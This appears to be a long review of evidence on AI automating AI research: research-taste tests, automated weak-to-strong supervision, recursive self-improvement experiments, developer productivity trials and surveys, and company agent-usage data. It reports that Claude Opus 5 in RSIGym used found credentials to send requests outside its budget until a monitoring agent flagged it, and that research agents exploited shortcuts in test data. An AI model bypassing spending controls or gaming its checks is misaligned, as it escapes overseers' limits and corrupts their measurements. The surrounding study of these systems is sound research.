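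The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress within a run usually slows. If an expert needs the last 20 GPU-hours for a tiny gain, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score in half the time. Growth models require the compute multiplier because they are based on inputs, but it makes the improvement look larger than the final scores do.

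Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict the outcomes of experiments. A researcher who can do this well can skip uninformative experiments. They compared the models' errors on 1,173 experiments from the main study with the error from simply repeating the previous score and with an estimate of the unavoidable error due to randomness in training and scoring. The best models had closed about half of the gap between the two. If the current trend continued, models would close 90% of it by October 2030, which is much slower progress than one would expect from the compute multiplier.

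### From taste to the growth condition

Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rise of about 15% per point in logarithmic terms. In the growth-model calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, research effort must rise by roughly 15% per point for acceleration to sustain itself, so *TasteVal* seems to put AI almost exactly at the threshold.

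But better taste saves experimental compute, which is only one input to research. With Ho and Whitfill's elasticity of two thirds, research effort would rise by about 10% per point (5% to 15% using the 95% interval for the trend). Faster coding would add to this, but the calculation assumes that AI chooses all the experiments and that savings on short, single-GPU tasks carry over to frontier research. The 10% figure is a much better starting point than a guess, but it doesn't measure the whole loop.

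Jaffe and Sherburn tried a similar substitution in the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress. Using their trend raised the model's probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste is enough to sustain the explosion, from 51% to 88%. It also moved the median arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and say progress could slow if it comes to depend on new ideas.

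### Weak-to-strong supervision

The most striking success for agents so far is on a research problem in AI safety. Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It serves as a model of how people might supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), a project at Anthropic, the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The measure of success was

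performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

A value of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

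The human score is a weak baseline. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours, compared with 800 for the agents. They also only tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. InnovationEval compared its agents with a successful published invention, so the two studies' results differ partly because their human baselines differ. Still, the agents' score of 0.97 is close to the maximum, and they succeeded with several ideas that the researchers had expected to fail.

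People also made some of the important choices. The researchers assigned each agent a different starting direction. When agents chose their own, they converged on a few directions and made slower progress. The researchers also picked models small enough to train in under two hours and worked hard to remove shortcuts from the data, but the agents still found some. On mathematics problems, for example, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often right, which let them score well without using the weak teacher.

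The results transferred only partly. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the top methods, which had closed 78% of the gap for a small model, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they adapted it poorly and had tried only a simple version.

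### When checking is cheap

Agents can make up for weaker judgement by trying more ideas, as long as each attempt is cheap to check. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1% of an agent's ideas work and each costs $1 to produce, while 10% of a researcher's ideas work and each costs $1,000. The expected cost of a success is

(cost of an idea + cost of checking it) / share of ideas that work

| Cost of checking an idea | Cost per success, agent | Cost per success, researcher |
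|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,100 | $10,100 |
| $110 | $11,100 | $11,100 |
| $100,000 | about $10 million | about $1 million |

With these numbers, the agent is the better choice only if a check costs less than $110. Checks cost well under that in the weak-to-strong project, where the agents could work by trial and error, submitting as many answers as they liked for automatic scoring.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a similar success at a larger scale. It gave an agent 11,000 H100-hours to find the best mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text, with everything else fixed. The agent raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%. People had used more than 200,000 H100-hours to find the starting mixture, though some of that compute went to comparing other datasets.

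InnovationEval also had an automatic score, but its agents still failed, so a score that is easy to compute isn't enough. The score also has to be reliable, because if luck can raise it as easily as a good idea can, more attempts mostly produce more false successes.

Growth models need the effect of AI on a whole research programme, which includes plenty of work without a quick and reliable check. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argue that the rest of the work could hold back overall progress through Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

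1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A hundredfold speed-up of half the work makes the whole only about twice as fast. The same speed-up of 90% of the work makes the whole about nine times as fast. This calculation is the constant-elasticity formula with σ = 0.5, so it assumes that more of the easy work can't readily replace the hard part. That assumption could be wrong, since a laboratory with very cheap experiments might need less judgement about which ones to run.

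It's also uncertain how much frontier progress depends on the hard part of research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that it may not require the skills they tested. Most of the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun came from fairly shallow ideas, and speeding up only a narrow range of research tasks could produce many similar improvements. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress on efficiency and other measurable goals but doubt that it would lead to explosive progress in general.

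People can also turn an open question into a measurable one, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues did. They now see designing good tests as the main bottleneck in this kind of research. The effect on the whole programme could be very large if a few days of test design let agents do months of work, but it will be much smaller if most questions can't be made measurable or agents keep finding shortcuts in the tests. How much research an agent replaces also depends on how long people spend preparing the problem and examining the results. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each *TasteVal* task took an average of 30 hours to design and build, and Kapoor and Narayanan report that their team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs of the shadow evaluations.

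## Experiments with systems that improve themselves repeatedly

Most tests of AI agents measure a single improvement. Whether a software intelligence explosion is possible depends on whether the improved system's next gain is larger, equal or smaller with the same resources. Few experiments have gone through several rounds of improvement, and even fewer have let the improved system do the next round of research.

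### The ratio of successive gains

The quantity to look for is

ratio = gain in one round / gain in the round before, at equal cost

If the ratio stays at 0.8, the total improvement cannot exceed five times the first gain, whereas the gains compound if it stays above 1. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses a similar criterion, under which a successor must achieve either a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed or a greater one with the same resources.

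A rising score doesn't show that the ratio is above 1. For example, a system could gain four points in every round while each round uses 1.5 times as many resources as the last.

| Round | Score (starting from 40) | Cost of the round | Points gained per $1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | $1,000 | 4.0 | |
| 2 | 48 | $1,500 | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 52 | $2,250 | 1.8 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 56 | $3,375 | 1.2 | 0.67 |

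The score rises by the same amount each round, but the return per dollar falls by a third each time. At a steady $1,000 a round, the next four points would take about five rounds. The return per dollar also depends on whether progress is measured in points or in errors removed, since going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half.

As in Burtsev's model, the ratio reflects both the feedback from better AI and the growing difficulty of research. To separate these effects, an experiment needs a control in which the original system makes every change, using the same compute and no feedback from its improved versions. Comparing the two shows how much of the improvement the original system would have found anyway. If each gain is 60% of the last in the control and 75% in the closed loop, the feedback helps, but not enough to stop the gains from shrinking.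 *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds a second control, which keeps the updated improver but withholds the knowledge it has acquired.

### A fixed researcher and a changing target

*RSIGym*, released in October 2026, lets experimenters decide what a research agent may change. The agent can change only the training data in the Data track, only the harness (the software around the model) in the Harness track, and both, along with the training settings, in the Joint track. The agent has no GPUs and sends all training and testing to remote services. A central service checks each request against the agent's permissions and remaining budget. When the money runs out, the service refuses further paid work and stops any training in progress.

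The standard budget was $500 per benchmark, which didn't cover the research agent's own thinking, so runs with equal budgets could use different amounts of AI labour. The separate billing also made it possible to bypass the budget. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found the credentials for its own model and sent 15 requests that weren't counted against the budget, before a monitoring agent reported it and the researchers stopped the run.

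In the Joint track, six agents worked on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and improved it in 29 of 30 combinations of agent and benchmark. Opus 5 did best, closing an average of 48% of the gap to a perfect score. It raised the model's score from 32% to 98% on competition mathematics, but only from 10% to 27% on tasks in a computer terminal. The agents could see the test tasks during development, so the scores may overstate the improvement.

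The experimenters also doubled the budget to $1,000 for two agents on two benchmarks. Three of the four scores rose, two of them by less than three points. Opus 5's score on the terminal tasks fell by six points, though it spent almost twice as much as before. With one run per setting, these results are very weak evidence about returns to compute. None of the runs used its whole budget, so the agents apparently judged that further spending wasn't worthwhile.

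*RSIGym* doesn't provide a ratio of successive gains, because the improved models never took over the research. It does provide some evidence about successive versions within a run. When Opus 5 revised an existing harness, the score on terminal tasks rose from 30% to 41%, mostly with the first rewrite. In the run closest to self-improvement, Qwen3.8-27B worked on a copy of itself. It chose a version that beat the original by 17 points on six tasks, but on all 37 tasks that version scored 56.3%, compared with 56.7% for the original. If that version had taken over the research, the next round would have started from a model no better than the original.

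Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoBench*, studied how progress changes as the same AI researcher keeps working. They gave each of five frontier models 24 hours and four GPUs to improve the weights and harness of a small agent. In the runs that succeeded, the first candidate typically delivered about three quarters of the total gain, partly because the starting agents were very weak. Most of them scored close to zero, and some couldn't follow the required format. Progress also slowed after the first candidate. In runs with at least five candidates, the share of candidates that set a new record fell by more than half between the first and second halves of the remaining development. Records become rarer in any random sequence, so Xiao and colleagues compared these results with runs in which they had shuffled the order of the candidates. Only the first half produced more records than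 the shuffled runs did.

Shi, He and colleagues (2026) used *A-Evolve-Training*, a system from Amazon, to fine-tune a much larger model, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron, for a public reasoning contest. In each of four rounds, seven AI workers tried different changes to the data and training while an eighth reran the baseline.

| Round | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score | Leaderboard gain |
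|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of roughly 4,000. The later gains look half as large as the earlier ones, but scores are rounded to two decimals, so a reported gain of 0.01 could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02. In round 3, the internal score rose sharply while the leaderboard score barely changed. The system detected that its internal test had become misleading, and in the next round it searched for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score.

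Each round started from the same base model and code. Only a written search policy carried over, listing the settings to keep and the dead ends to avoid. The weights and the research plan both improved, but the trained model never did any research. An earlier design, in which agents built on each other's intermediate results, failed because unnoticed variation accumulated along with the intended changes. The study lacks the control described above. The best of 28 attempts will usually beat the best of seven even without any learning between rounds, so some of the improvement could be luck.

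### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early system in which a coding agent edits its own program. The underlying language model stays frozen, so only the tools and workflow around it can improve. Over 80 iterations, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. In a control run where the original agent made all the modifications, the score improved at first but soon levelled off. The system also needed its archive of earlier versions. When it kept only the latest working version, a single bad rewrite made later improvements harder.

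The design assumes that a better coder is also better at improving its own code. Its successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), drops that assumption and makes the improvement procedure itself editable. To test that procedure, the team froze an improver, let it generate 50 new agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and measured how much the best agent gained. The original improver had a median gain of 0, compared with 0.63 for improvers that had evolved on other tasks. Transferring only the evolved improver gave 0.62, and transferring only the evolved task-solving code gave 0.10.

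This is good evidence that the method of improving got better, and that the benefit carried over to a new field. The gain is less impressive than it looks, since the starting agents scored 0 partly because they answered in the wrong format. The evidence for compounding is much weaker. After 200 iterations in which the improvers could keep changing themselves, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Earlier experience seems to have given the first group a head start, but the second group nearly caught up.

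The agent that performs best now may not produce the best successors. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), a system called the Huxley–Gödel Machine therefore evaluates each agent by the quality of its descendants.

The company Weco tested this question directly with AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the main run, in which AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites over eight days. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778 with a fixed budget for each evaluation. Five of the seven accepted rewrites came from the first 47 proposals and two from the remaining 52. But a separate agent, designed by people, proposed all the rewrites, so this run too had a fixed improver.

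Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test, in which they let the agent from step 47 propose the rewrites and compared it with the human-designed agent. Both started from the same code, with three runs of 50 steps each. The design is very good because both improvers face the same problem. The self-improved agent's runs ended at an average of 0.780, and the human-designed agent's at 0.782. The self-improved agent approached its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs are too few to conclude that it was faster. Srikanth and colleagues say that enough runs for a firm answer would be prohibitively expensive.

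### When the improved system takes over

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lets a system change both its weights and its harness, and each accepted version becomes the researcher for the next round. The experiments start with Qwen3.8-27B and allow ten rounds of three hours each. In the clearest case, the system had the general goal of using knowledge more accurately. It first changed its harness, which raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 82% to 85%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained on them, which raised the score to 88%.

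The two gains are equal, so the ratio is 1. But with 500 questions asked three times each, random variation in the answers could give the difference between the gains a standard error of up to about 2.3 points. The second gain could easily have been half the first or nearly double it. The two steps also changed different parts of the system and may not have required the same resources.

For comparison, Qu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra improve the same starting system without changing themselves. The two models reached 86.6% and 82.0%, but they stopped after about one and five hours, respectively, while the self-improving system worked for 28 hours. They also made no lasting changes to the weights. A better control would have had the original Qwen system make all the changes for the same length of time.

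### What stops the gains

A loop that changes only the harness can run out of ways to use a frozen model's existing abilities. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports 13 rounds of changes around a small Qwen model. The score rose from 0.156 to 0.204, 0.221 and 0.225, with each gain about a third of the previous one or less. The next two rounds produced no acceptable change. This early plateau was misleading, because a later version scored 0.305, and changes to the tools in rounds 6, 8 and 13 were among the most important. The recovery may also have been misleading, because the same harness scored only 0.269 when the model could take in longer texts.

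Training the weights as well can raise the limit, but later changes to the harness can undo the gains. In *CoEvoBench*, GPT-6 Astra trained a model that solved five more tasks than the untrained one. After Astra revised the harness, the same trained model solved four fewer. Retraining with the new harness restored a lead of four tasks. Part of each round's budget may therefore go to recovering gains from the previous round.

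Noise can also stop a loop or send it in the wrong direction, as in Qwen's attempt to improve itself. Repeating the tests reduces this risk but leaves less compute for trying new ideas.

Gains can also be limited to the tasks in the improvement loop. The knowledge-focused system in *RSI-Env* fell from 65% to 53% on a test of graduate-level science, although it improved at competition mathematics. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains transferred better. The best agent from its SWE-bench run scored 29% on a different coding benchmark, compared with 14% for the original agent. When the researchers replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original agent 19%.

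AIDE² improved on all four benchmarks outside its loop, including one on weather forecasting. But its final version was the best on only two, and the version from step 47 beat it on the others. The last two accepted rewrites raised the grade inside the loop without consistently helping elsewhere. A ratio based only on the loop's own tests would therefore overstate the later gains.

### From small loops to frontier development

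If gains levelled off in one of these experiments, that would be evidence against an explosion driven by changes to that model's harness. It would be much weaker evidence about frontier companies, which also develop new training methods and replace the model itself. The evidence would be stronger if newer and better models kept levelling off after about the same gain, including in loops that retrain the weights.

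Compounding gains would show that feedback can outweigh growing difficulty, at least for a while. But early gains may come largely from catching up, because most of these systems start well behind what people have already built, and the frozen models already contain a lot of information about existing tools and methods. A ratio that stayed above 1 after a system had overtaken the best human designs would be more significant. Even then, the gains might not hold at larger scale, and frontier training runs are too slow and expensive for a loop that tests dozens of versions.

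Two or three rounds are also too few to tell the possibilities apart. If each gain is 0.9 or 1.1 times the last, the second gains differ by only about 20%, but the tenth gains differ sixfold. A more informative experiment would repeat the ignition test with each new generation, giving the old and new improvers the same system and budget, to show how much better the improvers are getting. Giving the original improver each successive system would show how much harder the problem is getting.

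## Trials and surveys of researchers who use AI

At AI companies, people still choose the research directions but hand a growing share of the work to AI systems. Tests of agents working alone can't measure the resulting uplift, which is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it.

Comparing heavy users of AI with light users would give a poor estimate of AI's effect on speed, because heavy users may be better programmers or have work that suits AI. A randomised trial avoids this problem by deciding at random whether someone may use AI on each task, so the tasks with and without AI are otherwise alike on average. Any difference in speed too large to be chance must then come from AI.

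### A trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an influential trial of this kind, run at METR. The researchers paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The trial ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 tasks of about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they were free not to use AI.

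In one trial, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Earlier studies of real programming work had found output gains of 14–51%, but they counted lines of code or finished code changes, and AI can raise both counts without developers getting more done. Developers in the trial wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take when AI was allowed, even though they were slower.

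Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers' time forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, which suggests that they could forecast reasonably well in general and were wrong specifically about the effect of AI.

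The developers were free not to use AI, so they must have misjudged when it would help or used it for other reasons. Some said the work took less effort with AI. Screen recordings show that when using AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well, and Becker and colleagues thought that AI might substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Much of the experimental code in AI research is probably closer to those cases. The models tested are also long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence of present uplift. The gap between measured and perceived speed still matters, because most of the later evidence comes from people's own estimates.

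### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and in February METR (2026) explained why the results were unreliable. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

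Many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the uplift. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI speeds up by 5%, and one task, like the one just described, that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 19.1 hours with it, so AI makes the developer about twice as fast. If the developer holds back the long task, the measured saving is only 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers. But the twofold figure could also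 mislead, because without AI the developer might have decided that the long task wasn't worth 20 hours.

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to report how long each task took. Some also said the quality of the finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI.

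METR is considering several other designs, but most of them have problems. Randomly assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and differences between developers would make the result noisier. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent selection but make the work less realistic. Short, intensive trials with higher pay seem more promising, because more people might agree to work without AI for a few days than for months.

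### Asking people about their own productivity

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals because nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, 87 software engineers, and 129 academics and PhD students. For example, METR asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Across three such questions, the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. The median estimate for speed was 3.

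AI can increase the speed of people's work more than its value, because it makes some low-priority tasks quick enough to be worth doing. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI speeds up nothing else, the week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without it. The person appears almost four times as fast, but the website may add little to the research.

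The sample is far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and other participants came through its staff's professional networks or social media. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200. Two questions about value should have given nearly equivalent answers but didn't. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

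METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the 2025 trial, or their work may suit AI less. Participants also estimated that their uplift a year earlier, in March 2025, had been 1.3-fold. Developers in the first trial had believed their uplift was close to that when AI was in fact slowing them down. The two groups did different work, but the similarity suggests that survey participants could also have overestimated AI's benefit.

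Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. That condition should exclude some of the low-value work people take on only because they have AI, though they can still do unnecessary things within a worthwhile project. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording or their own biases. They were also rating their employer's product. Anthropic's earlier *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers such as getting less done "than before" or 20–40% more done in the same time. Such comparisons with the past can't separate the effect of AI from that of experience or better code.

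The system card for Mythos Preview describes a separate survey of 18 people about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance after three more months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspects these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with respondents, as happened with the previous model. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions, and found the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so the sample is not balanced, but first impressions of a new model seem to be unreliable.

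### What "four times as productive" could mean

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes several meanings of uplift. In the strongest sense, a fourfold uplift would be as useful to the company as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. In a weaker sense, last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. These two can be very different. A third sense is that AI would be as useful as hiring four times as many people, which would help less than making everyone four times as fast because people have to coordinate.

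Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that the uplift in the strongest sense was about 1.55-fold. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that coding agents alone plausibly gave individual researchers at Anthropic an uplift of more than twofold. Kwa inferred this from growth in the amount of code they merge, and METR's *Notes* summarises the argument. The table gives these estimates and the trial results in the same units, where 1 means that AI makes no difference.

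| Source | People | What it estimates | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 developers | Measured speed | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | The same developers | Perceived speed | 1.25 |
| METR's second trial | 10 returning developers | Measured speed | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) |
| METR's second trial | 47 new developers | Measured speed | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |
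| METR's survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Perceived value | 1.4–2 |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | The same workers | Perceived speed | 3 |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Perceived output | about 4 |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Outside estimate for Anthropic | Speed at all work | 1.55 |

One could correct the surveys using the error in the first trial, but the result depends heavily on the method. The developers took about 1.5 times as long with AI as they believed (1.19/0.80), and dividing Anthropic's fourfold estimate by 1.5 gives about 2.7. If the error is instead a fixed 39 percentage points, the difference between a believed saving of 20% and an actual loss of 19%, the corrected uplift is lower. A fourfold uplift is a time saving of 75%, and subtracting 39 points leaves 36%, or an uplift of about 1.6. There is no good reason to prefer either method, and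 the error may have changed since early 2025. Future trials should therefore also ask participants to estimate their own uplift, which would show how large the error is with current tools.

Researchers can also test people's estimates by asking what they would give up to keep AI. The median participant in METR's survey would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because a worker's employer receives much of the benefit. METR suggests that a future survey could take away participants' AI access for a month with some probability, so that their answers have consequences. If the researchers also paid participants the amount they had asked for, they might recruit some of the heavy users who refuse to join ordinary trials.

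### From faster tasks to faster research

By Amdahl's law, even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up a task would overstate how much it speeds up research. Suppose a project takes 40 hours of work, half of it coding, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The project then takes 25 hours, a speed-up of 1.6. If the researcher also has to wait 20 hours for experiments and can't do other useful work meanwhile, the total falls only from 60 hours to 45, a speed-up of 1.33.

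Compute can limit the gain further when many researchers share the same chips. If the chips are already fully occupied, preparing experiments 1.6 times as fast only makes the queue longer. Research speeds up only if AI helps researchers choose more informative experiments or use less compute for each one. But companies can move people to whichever step has become the slowest, so the long-run gain may be larger than the example suggests. At Anthropic, for instance, human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and an automated reviewer now also checks proposed changes.

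Redwood Research estimates the overall effect using the Cobb–Douglas formula, with an exponent of 0.55 on the speed of labour and 0.45 on experimental compute. If compute is fixed and all labour becomes four times as fast, software research speeds up about 2.15-fold. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs, whose growth doesn't speed up. Total progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much the result depends on it. The second row uses one third, labour's share in Ho and Whitfill's rough estimate for AI companies.

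| Exponent on labour | Total AI progress if labour is 1.55 times as fast | If 2 times as fast | If 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.39 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 0.70 | 1.24 | 1.42 | 2.09 |

Uncertainty about uplift matters at least as much here as uncertainty about the exponent. With the middle exponent of 0.55, total progress increases by 18% if Redwood Research's guess about uplift is right and by 76% if the strongest reading of the staff poll is right.

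Anthropic also concludes that a fourfold uplift less than doubles the pace of overall progress, because promising ideas still have to be tested at scale. It estimates that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what was observed. Redwood Research thinks about fivefold would be enough. In Redwood's formula, Anthropic's figure corresponds to an exponent of only about 0.25 and a present gain of roughly 1.3-fold. Redwood suspects that the poll may not measure any precise kind of uplift, in which case the two estimates aren't really comparable. If Anthropic does mean labour that is 40 times as fast, the two organisations disagree greatly about how much compute limits research.

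### Comparing one model with the next

The growth condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research effort. Comparing researchers with and without AI shows only the total gain so far. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask for a randomised trial that measures the benefit of extra capability, which in practice means giving some researchers a newer model and others an older one. Researchers should be much more willing to join such a trial than one in which some of them had to work without AI. The company could also hide which model each person is using, which is impossible when one group has no AI, though experienced users might still guess.

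They don't specify a sample size, but the first METR trial allows a rough estimate. Its confidence interval implies that completion times, adjusted for difficulty, had a standard deviation of about 0.62 on a log scale. The table applies the sample-size rule used earlier for trials of research teams. It compares the gain needed at the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, about 15% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the 9% per point that Cunningham and colleagues derived from Anthropic's poll.

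| Gap between the two models | Speed-up at the threshold | Speed-up at 9% per point | Tasks per group to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.17 | 1.09 | about 1,340 |
| 4 points | 1.85 | 1.41 | about 84 |
| 8 points | 3.42 | 2.00 | about 21 |

A trial comparing two models one point apart, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, would need about 2,700 tasks, 11 times as many as the first METR trial had. If each task took two hours, 50 researchers who spent half their working time on the trial could finish in five to six weeks. If the models were four points apart, 17 researchers who also spent half their time on it could finish in a week.

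But two-hour tasks leave out most of what makes research slow. If the unit were a two-week project and projects varied as much as METR's tasks did, 28 researchers would need about 12 weeks to compare models four points apart. If projects varied more, with a standard deviation of 1, the comparison would take about 32 weeks. The company would probably have newer models by then, and might not want to keep half its researchers on an older one for so long.

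These calculations treat a gain in researchers' speed as an equal gain in research effort. If labour's exponent is only one third, researchers would have to become about 59% faster per point for research effort to rise by 15%. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55, they would have to become about 32% faster. These gains would be much easier to tell apart from a 9% gain. Even with models one point apart, a trial would need roughly 40 tasks per group to detect the difference in the first case and 160 in the second. The company would then need a good estimate of the exponent more than a larger trial. It would also have to count any experimental compute saved by the newer model's better research taste.

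The trial would also have to give researchers time to change how they work. Those who have just received a new model may still give it the same small tasks as the old one, and discover only after some weeks that it can handle larger ones. A short trial would miss the gain from those larger tasks. Switching models at random from task to task would make the comparison more precise but give people little chance to adapt. Assigning each person one model for several months would allow them to adapt but require more participants.

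## Records from inside the AI companies

AI companies already have data on thousands of real research tasks because agents log what they do. The companies can study these logs without asking anyone to work without a model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* sorted its data into three groups: inputs to research, the process that turns those inputs into better models, and outputs (gains in what the models can do). Inputs are the easiest to count, while outputs matter most for a software intelligence explosion but appear last.

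### Spending on agents

In mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026). By October the median was $2,400 a day, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000. The agents' running time also grew, from 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday in August to about 8 in October. The October figure is converted from the 5.7 per researcher per calendar day that Infobae reports, assuming a five-day week.

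These figures don't show how much research the agents did. Spending rises when people switch to a more expensive model, and an agent can work for hours on an approach that fails. List prices may also be well above OpenAI's own costs.

Growth models use the agents' share of the research budget as an input, and median use is a poor guide to that share because use is so uneven. If the top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 a day and the next four tenths at least $2,400, the average was at least $3,260 a day, or more than $800,000 per researcher over 250 working days. But OpenAI's two reports don't give its spending on experimental compute, so outsiders can't calculate the share.

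### Success on real tasks

OpenAI also estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. According to its September report, an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded on tasks that have a clear outcome, and OpenAI groups these tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Between March and October, the success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

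Success rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
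| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

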